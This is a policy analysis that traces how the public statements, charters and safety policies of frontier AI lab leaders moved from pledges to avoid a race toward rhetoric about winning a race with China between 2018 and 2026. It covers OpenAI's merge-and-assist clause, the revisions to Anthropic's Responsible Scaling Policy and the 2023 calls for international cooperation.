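# From race-avoidance pledges to race rhetoric in frontier AI lab leaders' statements

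## What a race means here, and how a change in rhetoric can be dated

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leaders have talked publicly about a race to build advanced AI since at least 2018, and at first OpenAI mostly warned against one. In its charter that year, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that got close to the goal first. In 2023 the heads of several labs called for international cooperation on AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made that case to an audience in Beijing. By 2024 and 2025 the same people were arguing that the United States, or the democracies together, had to stay ahead of China. In 2026 several of them proposed slowing down, but their terms still depend on what China does.

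That much is easy to establish. It is harder to date the change in each leader's rhetoric, and harder still to tell whether the leader's views had changed or the leader was only addressing a different audience.

Most of the statements in this report come from five people. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI researchers. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and now heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also builds AI models.

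People who name a finish line for the race usually name artificial general intelligence, or AGI. This report uses OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Academics often set the bar higher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as matching the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which might follow soon after, as far more capable still. Some people believe that whoever gets there first could dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). Advocates of racing rarely use the phrase, but without some belief of this kind there is little reason to try to come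 first.

Compute means the chips and data-center capacity that companies use to train and run models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the best chips, so Washington can restrict who buys them. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials' concern in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI had by then narrowed to a concern that China, an authoritarian state, might reach AGI first.

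### Three meanings of one word

A race between developers is a competition among companies or projects to build the most capable AI first. OpenAI worried about this kind of race in its charter, in a passage that warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and mentions no country. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still described OpenAI's promise as one to assist other organizations "instead of racing with them".

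The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race between countries: "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". An offer to stop sounds more reckless from a government than from a company because the government has more to lose. A company that drops out of a race with its competitors loses customers and perhaps its best researchers, so its offer can sound prudent. A country that drops out may lose its security, if those who believe in the race are right.

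In Anthropic's "race to the top," the third kind of race, companies compete on safety practices. When one lab adopts a stricter testing policy, customers and employees start to expect the same of its rivals, and good practice spreads. Anthropic says it wants this race, so it is encouraging its competitors to take part, which people worried about the other two races would not do. But a lab's example influences its rivals only if the lab is near the frontier, so a company that wants to lead the race to the top also has a reason to stay in the race between developers.

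Other writers also distinguish races between companies from races between countries. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses a military arms race and a corporate race separately. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Problems arise when a speaker shifts from one kind of race to the other. A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) claims that the existing AGI race is mostly among American companies, and that talk of China serves to justify progress at all costs. If that is right, a lab leader who cites China as the reason to hurry is leaving out the lab's American competitors.

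Even between countries, "race" can mean several kinds of contest. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, distinguishes four. A simple race has a benchmark to reach and a single winner. An arms race depends on secrecy and denial. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners, and the outcome of a platform race depends on whose ecosystem the world adopts. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and the United States, thinks Washington is running the first two while China increasingly competes in the others. Legal critics writing in Lawfare in May 2026 reject the metaphor altogether. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks and rivals copy it quickly.

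Because of these differences, people who agree that America must win can want opposite policies. Amodei has called for tighter export controls. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. So race rhetoric, meaning public language that treats AI as a contest one's own country or bloc must win, does not by itself show which policies a speaker wants.

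### Talk of a race and an actual race

The other distinction that matters here is between the race narrative and an actual competitive race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), by two Cambridge researchers, predates most of the record and examines the risks of each separately. It says the narrative reflected real shifts, as industry groups competed for a limited pool of researchers and states such as China announced ambitions to lead. An actual race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. But the narrative can do damage even where no race exists yet, and the paper looks for other ways to describe the rush toward powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, a group of British experts returned to the point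 in a set of Cambridge essays, arguing that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself.

The evidence that China is not racing to AGI comes mostly from its published plans and its spending. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring paths toward general AI. Beijing has not concentrated the country's compute in one place, as a serious state-led attempt would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies with AGI ambitions, had raised about \$2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested \$13 billion in OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not racing in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, and Rendall and colleagues agree that China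 does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Some evidence does support the race narrative. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all declared an interest in AGI, and a government plan that omits a goal does not prove that nobody is pursuing it. Graylin, a critic of the race narrative, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The competition in capabilities is therefore real, whatever the two governments want from it. There are also fewer independent sceptics than there appear to be, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research behind the Transformer article. Agreement among those sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

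Whether a rival races also depends partly on one's own actions. Two of Rendall's co-authors had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes sense only if the opponent is certain to race, which they find implausible, and that deterrence and cooperation can influence the opponent's choice. That influence is the main reason to care what lab leaders say. Dating their words doesn't require settling whether there is a race, since a leader can sincerely believe in a race that does not exist or keep quiet about one that does. A leader's statement about China's ambitions is much better evidence about the leader than about China.

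### Four questions and a rule for dating

The same questions apply to every statement, whether it comes from a charter or a Senate hearing:

1. Who is the rival? It may be another company, China, authoritarian states in general, or nobody.
2. Is a lead an aim?
3. Does the speaker seek cooperation with China, attach conditions to it, or reject it? Many statements are silent on this.
4. Does the speaker want more speed or less, and for whom?

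OpenAI's charter shows why no single answer is enough. In it, the rivals are other projects. OpenAI commits to cooperating with other institutions in a "global community", does not mention China, and calls for restraint in the last stage before AGI. But it also says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The best-known pledge to avoid a race already included an aim close to taking the lead, so wanting to be in front cannot mark the change in rhetoric.

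A leader's turn to race rhetoric therefore dates from the first public statement that both names China or authoritarian states as the rival and presents a lead over them as the goal. "Authoritarian states" counts because American speakers often use the phrase when they mainly mean China.

The rule leaves out the fourth question because wanting a national lead is compatible with either answer. Someone can want export controls to hold China back so that American labs have time to slow down. Zuckerberg, by contrast, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

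Zuckerberg is also the hard case to classify. In April 2018, when senators questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that if America restricted work on things like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". On a strict reading this falls just short of the rule, because the rivals are companies and the aim is to avoid falling behind. A looser reading would count it as a race argument, made in the same month that OpenAI published its charter. Either way, he tells us little about leaders who abandoned a pledge, since Meta had made none like OpenAI's. His testimony does show that the language was already available in 2018, when OpenAI could have written about China but did not. China's State Council had announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be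 a world leader in AI by 2030, and American alarm began that year.

### Why the audience matters

*Mainframes*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the way opinion makers frame AI as a sign of whether attitudes are growing more cooperative or more competitive. That is reasonable for a large body of text, but a single speaker's framing also changes with the audience.

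Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023 and addressed the Beijing conference in June. A guest in Beijing has a reason to stress cooperation, and a witness in Washington has a reason to stress what is good for America. Any difference between the two appearances could therefore reflect the audience rather than a change of mind. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of their common assumptions, the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. Altman connected AI development with American values by talking about small businesses. Some patriotic language is therefore normal in Senate testimony and isn't enough to establish a change in rhetoric.

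Lobbying papers have a similar bias. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wrote in terms of international competition when the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy in 2025. They were writing to a government that wanted to hear about winning. An essay that a chief executive publishes unprompted is better evidence of conviction, though the executive still has readers to please. A company policy changes slowly and is shaped by many people, so it is better evidence of the institution's views than of its leader's.

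Private records can show that an argument is older than its first public use. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden administration officials brought up China in every background conversation, whatever they were saying in public. According to the New Yorker, Altman was telling US intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project as early as 2017. If so, the date of his public turn marks when he became willing to make the argument openly, which may be years after he first thought of it. It is safest to compare statements of the same kind, such as testimony with earlier testimony or policy with earlier policy. A shift that appears in several kinds of statement at about the same time is the best sign that more than the audience changed.

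### Main dates, 2018 to 2026

- 5 February 2018: Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh publish *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its charter.
- April 2018: Zuckerberg tells the Senate about Chinese competitors.
- 2021: Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposes chip export controls on China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
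- May 2023: Altman testifies to the Senate.
- 30 May 2023: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI.
- June 2023: Altman addresses a conference in Beijing.
- July 2024: Altman publishes an op-ed on AI and authoritarian states.
- October 2024: Amodei publishes the essay "Machines of Loving Grace".
- November 2024: A congressional commission on China recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" program for AGI.
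- 20 January 2025: Donald Trump takes office, and the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- March 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send the White House their comments on AI strategy.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- April 2026: OpenAI issues new principles, the subject of Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026).
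- August 2026: Zuckerberg publishes "The future is for everyone".
- Autumn 2026: Leaders of several frontier labs call for slower AI development.

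## Charters and safety policies: from OpenAI's 2018 pledge to the 2026 revisions

OpenAI made its pledge about racing in one short paragraph of its April 2018 charter, under the heading "Long-term safety". The paragraph begins with a concern about "late-stage AGI development". OpenAI feared a race in the final stage, when whoever was close to AGI would have the most to gain by cutting safety work, rather than ordinary competition between research labs. On this wording, a lab could compete hard for years and still comply with the charter, provided it stopped in time.

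In the charter, OpenAI then promises that if another project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. People now call this the merge-and-assist clause, although the word "merge" does not appear in it. The promise fits a line near the top of the charter, where OpenAI says it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI.

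The other project had to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", but OpenAI defined neither term. "Value-aligned" presumably means that the project shares OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity. "Safety-conscious" could mean anything from having a published safety policy to being willing to delay a launch. "Project" is also broad enough to cover a company, a university or a state laboratory. The charter names no country, so whether a lab is American or Chinese does not determine whether it qualifies.

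OpenAI said a "typical" condition for triggering the promise "might" be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It did not say who would estimate the chance. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research over time for safety and security reasons. If other labs did the same, outsiders would find it harder to tell which labs were close to AGI.

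The clause is also in tension with the next part of the charter, where OpenAI states that it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI has to assist only a project that gets close "before we do", so the better it does at staying in front, the less likely it is ever to have to assist anyone. Staying in front would also take what the charter calls "substantial resources", which OpenAI's leaders had already discussed privately in 2017.

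### Why two developers might both skip a safety test

A small example shows what the clause was for. Suppose two labs, A and B, are level, and each can finish AGI sooner by skipping a long safety test. The first to finish gains 100 and the other gains nothing. A tested system is safe. An untested system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs each lab 200. The average results are:

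| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A −40, B 40 |
| **A skips the test** | A 40, B −40 | A 0, B 0 |

If both test, each has an even chance of gaining 100, so each can expect 50. If only A skips testing, A is sure to finish first and gains 100 four times in five, an average of 80. The risk of disaster reduces that to 40. B gets no prize and bears the same risk, so it can expect to lose 40. If both skip testing, each can expect to gain 40 from the prize and lose 40 to the risk, which leaves zero.

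If A trusts B to test, A does better by testing too, scoring 50 instead of 40. If A is sure that B will skip, A expects −40 from testing and 0 from skipping. Testing wouldn't make A safer in that case, because B's untested system would arrive first and the chance of disaster would still be 20 percent. Once A puts the chance that B will skip above one in five, A does better on average by skipping. At 30 percent, for example, A expects 23 from testing and 28 from skipping. B can do the same sums, so both labs may skip testing even though each would prefer that both test.

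Suppose A pulls slightly ahead and B has promised to stop and assist. A can then test without being overtaken. It expects 100 from testing and only 40 from skipping the tests, so it tests. B gives up the 40 it could have expected from rushing past A. If B cares only about its own prize, it has a good reason to break its promise. If it counts a safe AGI built by A as a success for its own mission, as OpenAI said it would, the outcome is worth nearly 100 to B and the promise is easy to keep.

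The pledge's vague terms bring back the incentive to race. A may put its chance of success within two years at 60 percent while B puts A's chance at 45, so B's promise does not yet apply. B may also decide that A's test is too weak to count as safety-conscious. Either way, B can keep competing without ever clearly breaking its promise. A knows this in advance, and if it doubts the promise enough, it has a reason to hurry again.

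OpenAI also made the promise alone. This might have reassured a rival that feared OpenAI, but it didn't protect OpenAI against any other developer. A third developer makes the problem worse, because even if two joined forces, they would still have to compete with the third.

### From the Microsoft deal to OpenAI's new principles

The clause faced a more practical obstacle in 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. The blogger thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei, then still at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving merge-and-assist at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read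 it aloud to him.

Tech Brew's account of Amodei's support for the clause relies on his own notes, and he now runs a competitor, so this is one side's version. A veto over mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from helping a rival in smaller ways. But if the account is right, within about fifteen months of the charter a commercial partner could block a merger, the fullest form of the promised help, even though the charter's text had not changed.

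OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), on 26 April 2026. It sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention a race or China, and it does not repeat the merge-and-assist pledge. Altman's main worry about competition is that a "small handful of companies" could end up controlling superintelligence. He proposes putting AI into as many hands as possible, which is also OpenAI's business. He defends buying huge amounts of compute while revenue is relatively small, and building data centers around the world, as ways to make prosperity universal.

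The closest equivalent to the old clause appears under resilience. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international bodies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the 2018 promise in some ways, since it includes governments, covers social as well as technical problems, and does not require the other project to be ahead. But Altman writes only that OpenAI expects to collaborate, whereas the charter committed it to stop. He names no trigger and never says that OpenAI would give up its own attempt.

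Under the principle of adaptability, Altman promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he does not mention the charter or explain what happened to its best-known promise. The charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, with the race passage intact and the same wording as the copy in AGORA, an independent archive of AI policy documents. On 3 June, however, OpenAI (2026) described its work in a public policy agenda as "guided by five core principles", and listed the new ones. OpenAI has not repealed the race clause, but the five principles do not include it.

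In the same week, on 27 April, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that another promise tied to AGI appeared to have lapsed. Under this long-standing term of their partnership, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Nothing shows that OpenAI planned the two changes together, but both leave the company with fewer obligations that depend on deciding when AGI is near.

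By the end of the year OpenAI was describing competition more favorably. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". They add that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They also propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so the 2018 worry has not disappeared. But they praise competition while looking ahead to superintelligence, even though the 2018 charter warned about competition in the last stage before AGI.

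### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its exceptions

Anthropic's pledge was to limit itself rather than to help a rival. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

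Even then the promise had an exception for competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, lowered the bar considerably, requiring only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers still took the pause commitment to be binding.

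OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to let it "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the companies were signaling that nothing they said about safety was "carved in stone". Both companies' policies therefore allowed a rival's carelessness to excuse their own before February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and moved the idea from a footnote to the introduction.

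Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group contains its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The second group contains more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop the best-resourced governments from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

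An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay for safety. The main case is when Anthropic is in the lead. It must have built, or be about to build, a "highly capable" model and have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". At the time, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

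In the second case, every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument of its own, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar cost, but does not necessarily promise to delay while it does so.

In the earlier example of labs A and B, testing earns A 100 and skipping earns it 40 when no rival is close behind. With a careful rival, testing earns 50 and skipping 40. Anthropic promises to delay in these two situations, where the numbers already favor testing. It promises nothing when a rival is both close and careless, which is the situation that makes labs skip tests. The promises can still do some good, since a rival who believes them has less reason to fear Anthropic. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is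 in, and neither promise to delay applies without clear or strong evidence.

In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop if it was behind its competitors, whereas in 2026 Anthropic promised to slow down if it had a large enough lead.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic calls the difficulty a "collective action problem". Its previous policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but the public faces the combined risk from all developers' models. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It changed the rule in anticipation, conceding that "this situation has not yet arisen". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little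 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The example supports only part of this. When B skips its test, A loses the race by being cautious, and the risk stays at 20 percent. Anthropic goes further and argues that a lone pause could make the world *less* safe. This assumes that having Anthropic at the frontier lowers the risk from everyone's models, which Amodei defends with his "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the phrase never meant rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the acceleration outweighs the good example, the case for dropping the pause commitment is much weaker.

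Anthropic's second reason was that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company an incentive not to make the declaration. A weaker rule without that incentive can leave the public better informed.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. The question matters because 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modeled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund share the worry and add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, which might have pushed governments to act on the problem Anthropic describes. A report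 calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company carried on anyway. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for it.

They nonetheless came to view the revision more favorably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. That is a reasonable defense of the new text but a weak defense of the old one. For more than two years, Anthropic received credit for a commitment that many people thought was firmer than it was, and it did not correct them.

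The new version does add requirements for using one kind of race argument. If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to the danger, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic still chooses what to redact, and in most cases it judges its own progress.

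### What formal texts can date

Companies write charters and safety policies deliberately, and the texts can be dated precisely. Anthropic's board must approve each change to its policy, and the company publishes a log of the differences. A charter is also less likely than a speech to be tailored to a particular audience. OpenAI addressed its charter to everyone, whereas Jack Clark, testifying for the company days later, was speaking to Congress. Fortune (2026) found from OpenAI's tax forms that the company had changed its mission statement six times in nine years of filings, and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form.

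The revisions changed how each company said it would treat other companies, but they do not mark a turn to race rhetoric about China. OpenAI's charter and its 2026 principles do not mention China. The competitors in Anthropic's appendix are AI developers, and elsewhere its policy mentions states mainly as possible thieves of models or as regulators who should harmonize their rules. Someone who read only these texts would miss the national argument that Amodei was making in his essays by October 2024, the month Anthropic widened its competitor exception.

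Formal texts also tend to change later than the thinking or conduct they describe. OpenAI's charter stayed the same through the Microsoft deal, and Anthropic's competitor exception was more than two years old when it became the policy's central argument. A company therefore changed its mind no later than the date of a revision, and possibly much earlier.

Later in 2026, Anthropic's conduct moved the other way, toward more caution, and its written policy again lagged behind. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and said this had always been true. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July, kept the condition about a significant lead but added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

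*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low at the time. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two judgments can both be true because the policy counts expected progress across models as well as the abilities of any one model.

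So Anthropic may have satisfied the first half of its lead condition, which covers models it is about to build. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and in the filing Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A page Anthropic updated on 2 December still listed the July version as its current policy (Anthropic, 2026).

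## The 2023 calls for international cooperation, including with China

Neither OpenAI's charter nor the plan for governing superintelligence that the company published on 22 May 2023 mentioned any country. On 10 June, Altman spoke by video to Chinese researchers in Beijing and told them that making AI safe would need their help. By November, the heads of three frontier labs had signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies had attended a summit in Britain with Chinese officials. Lab leaders mostly called for shared research or shared rules that year, and very little of what they proposed would have slowed AI development.

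### An inspectorate for superintelligence

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, suggested that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year. They wrote that the world would probably also need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They also called for a way to make superintelligence safe, which they described as an open research question.

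The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. The AI version would cover every project above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Altman and his colleagues thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies would first follow the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

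Inspection would help labs A and B in the earlier example, because an inspector could assure each that the other was not skipping its safety test. But the inspector would need access to every lab near the frontier. If the authority covered American labs but not Chinese ones, the American labs still wouldn't know whether the Chinese labs were skipping tests. The plan therefore depends on China joining once Chinese labs are near the frontier, although OpenAI did not mention China.

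The IAEA is a less encouraging precedent than it sounds, because it mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia and China have kept theirs. In AI, the labs that would most need inspecting are in the United States and China. Watson rejected the IAEA model in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, an article for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington.

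The only restraint in OpenAI's plan was a yearly limit on capability growth, which was one of two options and had no number or date. OpenAI argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because it would take something like a global surveillance regime. It also wanted to exempt models below a capability threshold from licenses and audits, and judged the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so nothing it was selling at the time would have needed an inspection.

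Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The single-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were among more than 350 signatories, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

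The statement names no country and proposes no policy. An open letter in March had called for a pause in AI development, and Altman had criticized it for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. As Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) pointed out, the new statement dropped the pause, so people who had refused to sign the first letter could sign this one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* went further and called for global action on the scale of past cooperation over nuclear war, but the three chief executives signed the statement, not the press release.

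### Altman's address in Beijing

Altman spent much of May and June 2023 traveling. According to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023), he and his team visited 25 cities on six continents in four weeks, meeting users, developers and heads of state. He spoke by video to an audience in Beijing on 10 June, the same weekend he met South Korea's president in Seoul.

Altman was asking for help from a state-backed competitor. His host, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a nonprofit research institute that builds its own large models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) reported that China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government support the academy, and that Microsoft's president had named it as one of three frontrunners in AI innovation.

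LeCun, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and representatives of Anthropic and Nvidia spoke at the same conference as Altman, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. So did people from Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK, both of which were under American sanctions.

Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) gives the fullest account of what Altman wanted. He asked for international norms and standards, developed through an inclusive process and applied the same way everywhere. He wanted countries to build trust that powerful systems were being developed safely, in a way others could verify. He also asked researchers to share technical advances in AGI safety more widely, while respecting intellectual property.

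One of his reasons was the difficulty of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He told the conference that China had "some of the best AI talent in the world" and that solving alignment "requires the best minds from around the world". His other reason was urgency, because he thought AGI might surpass human experts in nearly every field within a decade. He said "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher". *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he conceded great powers have their differences but said they had always found ways to cooperate, even in the most difficult times.

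Headlines made the speech sound bolder than it was. The line that China should "play a key role" in shaping AI guardrails is Bloomberg's paraphrase. In the remarks Bloomberg quotes, Altman praises Chinese researchers and asks for their help, but doesn't specify how much say Beijing should have over the rules. None of these three accounts reports him asking anyone to slow down or objecting to American chip controls. Global Times complained about the controls in its article on the speech, so it would probably have quoted any objection he made to them.

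### The reaction in Washington

Three days after the speech, Geoffrey Cain, an investigative journalist who had documented the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism*, Cain (2023) called Altman's appeal "curious and mind-boggling". Cain argued that if Altman planned to cooperate with Chinese developers, he should find out who they were, because some of the conference's speakers worked for companies that had helped build the surveillance system.

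Cain argued more broadly that Chinese companies cannot refuse the Communist Party, so whatever Americans share with them will end up serving repression. He wanted the United States to lead in writing global AI standards and to keep its most advanced technology out of China. He also suggested that Congress consider prison terms for American executives who work with a Chinese partner to develop AI that the party is likely to use for oppression. On the same day, *WHAT?* (2023), from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, attacked Altman for promoting cooperation with "the murderous CCP".

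Most of Cain's evidence is about cameras, facial recognition and voice recognition, while Altman was asking for cooperation on safety research. The objection still partly applies, because alignment research is useful for more than safety. In Beijing, Altman cited GPT-4 as a success for OpenAI's alignment work because its answers matched human values better. Two months earlier, Chinese regulators had published draft rules requiring chatbots to follow "socialist core values". A method that makes a model behave more reliably as its developer wants would help a company meet that requirement.

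Altman had little reason to expect support at home for cooperation with China. After he appeared before the Senate in May, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described the overall risk as "allowing China to win the AI race", according to Fox News' *Lawmakers reveal AI concerns over 'future of humanity'*. The race argument was already common in Washington, but Altman did not use it in Beijing.

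### Musk, Hassabis and Amodei

Musk made the case for cooperation to Gallagher in a live Twitter discussion in July 2023. He said China was on "Team Humanity" and was interested in an international framework for regulating AI. He had recently visited the country and warned its leaders that a digital superintelligence could take over from them. Edgerton, reporting for Bloomberg, also quoted him admitting to "some vested interests in China". Tesla, his car company, has a large factory in Shanghai. Butts reported in the South China Morning Post that Musk called himself "kind of pro-China".

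Musk's warning to Chinese leaders appealed to their self-interest, since a ruling party that fears losing power to a machine has reason to want limits on it. Gallagher doubted that this would be enough and asked whether China had ever played a constructive role in the international institutions it already belonged to.

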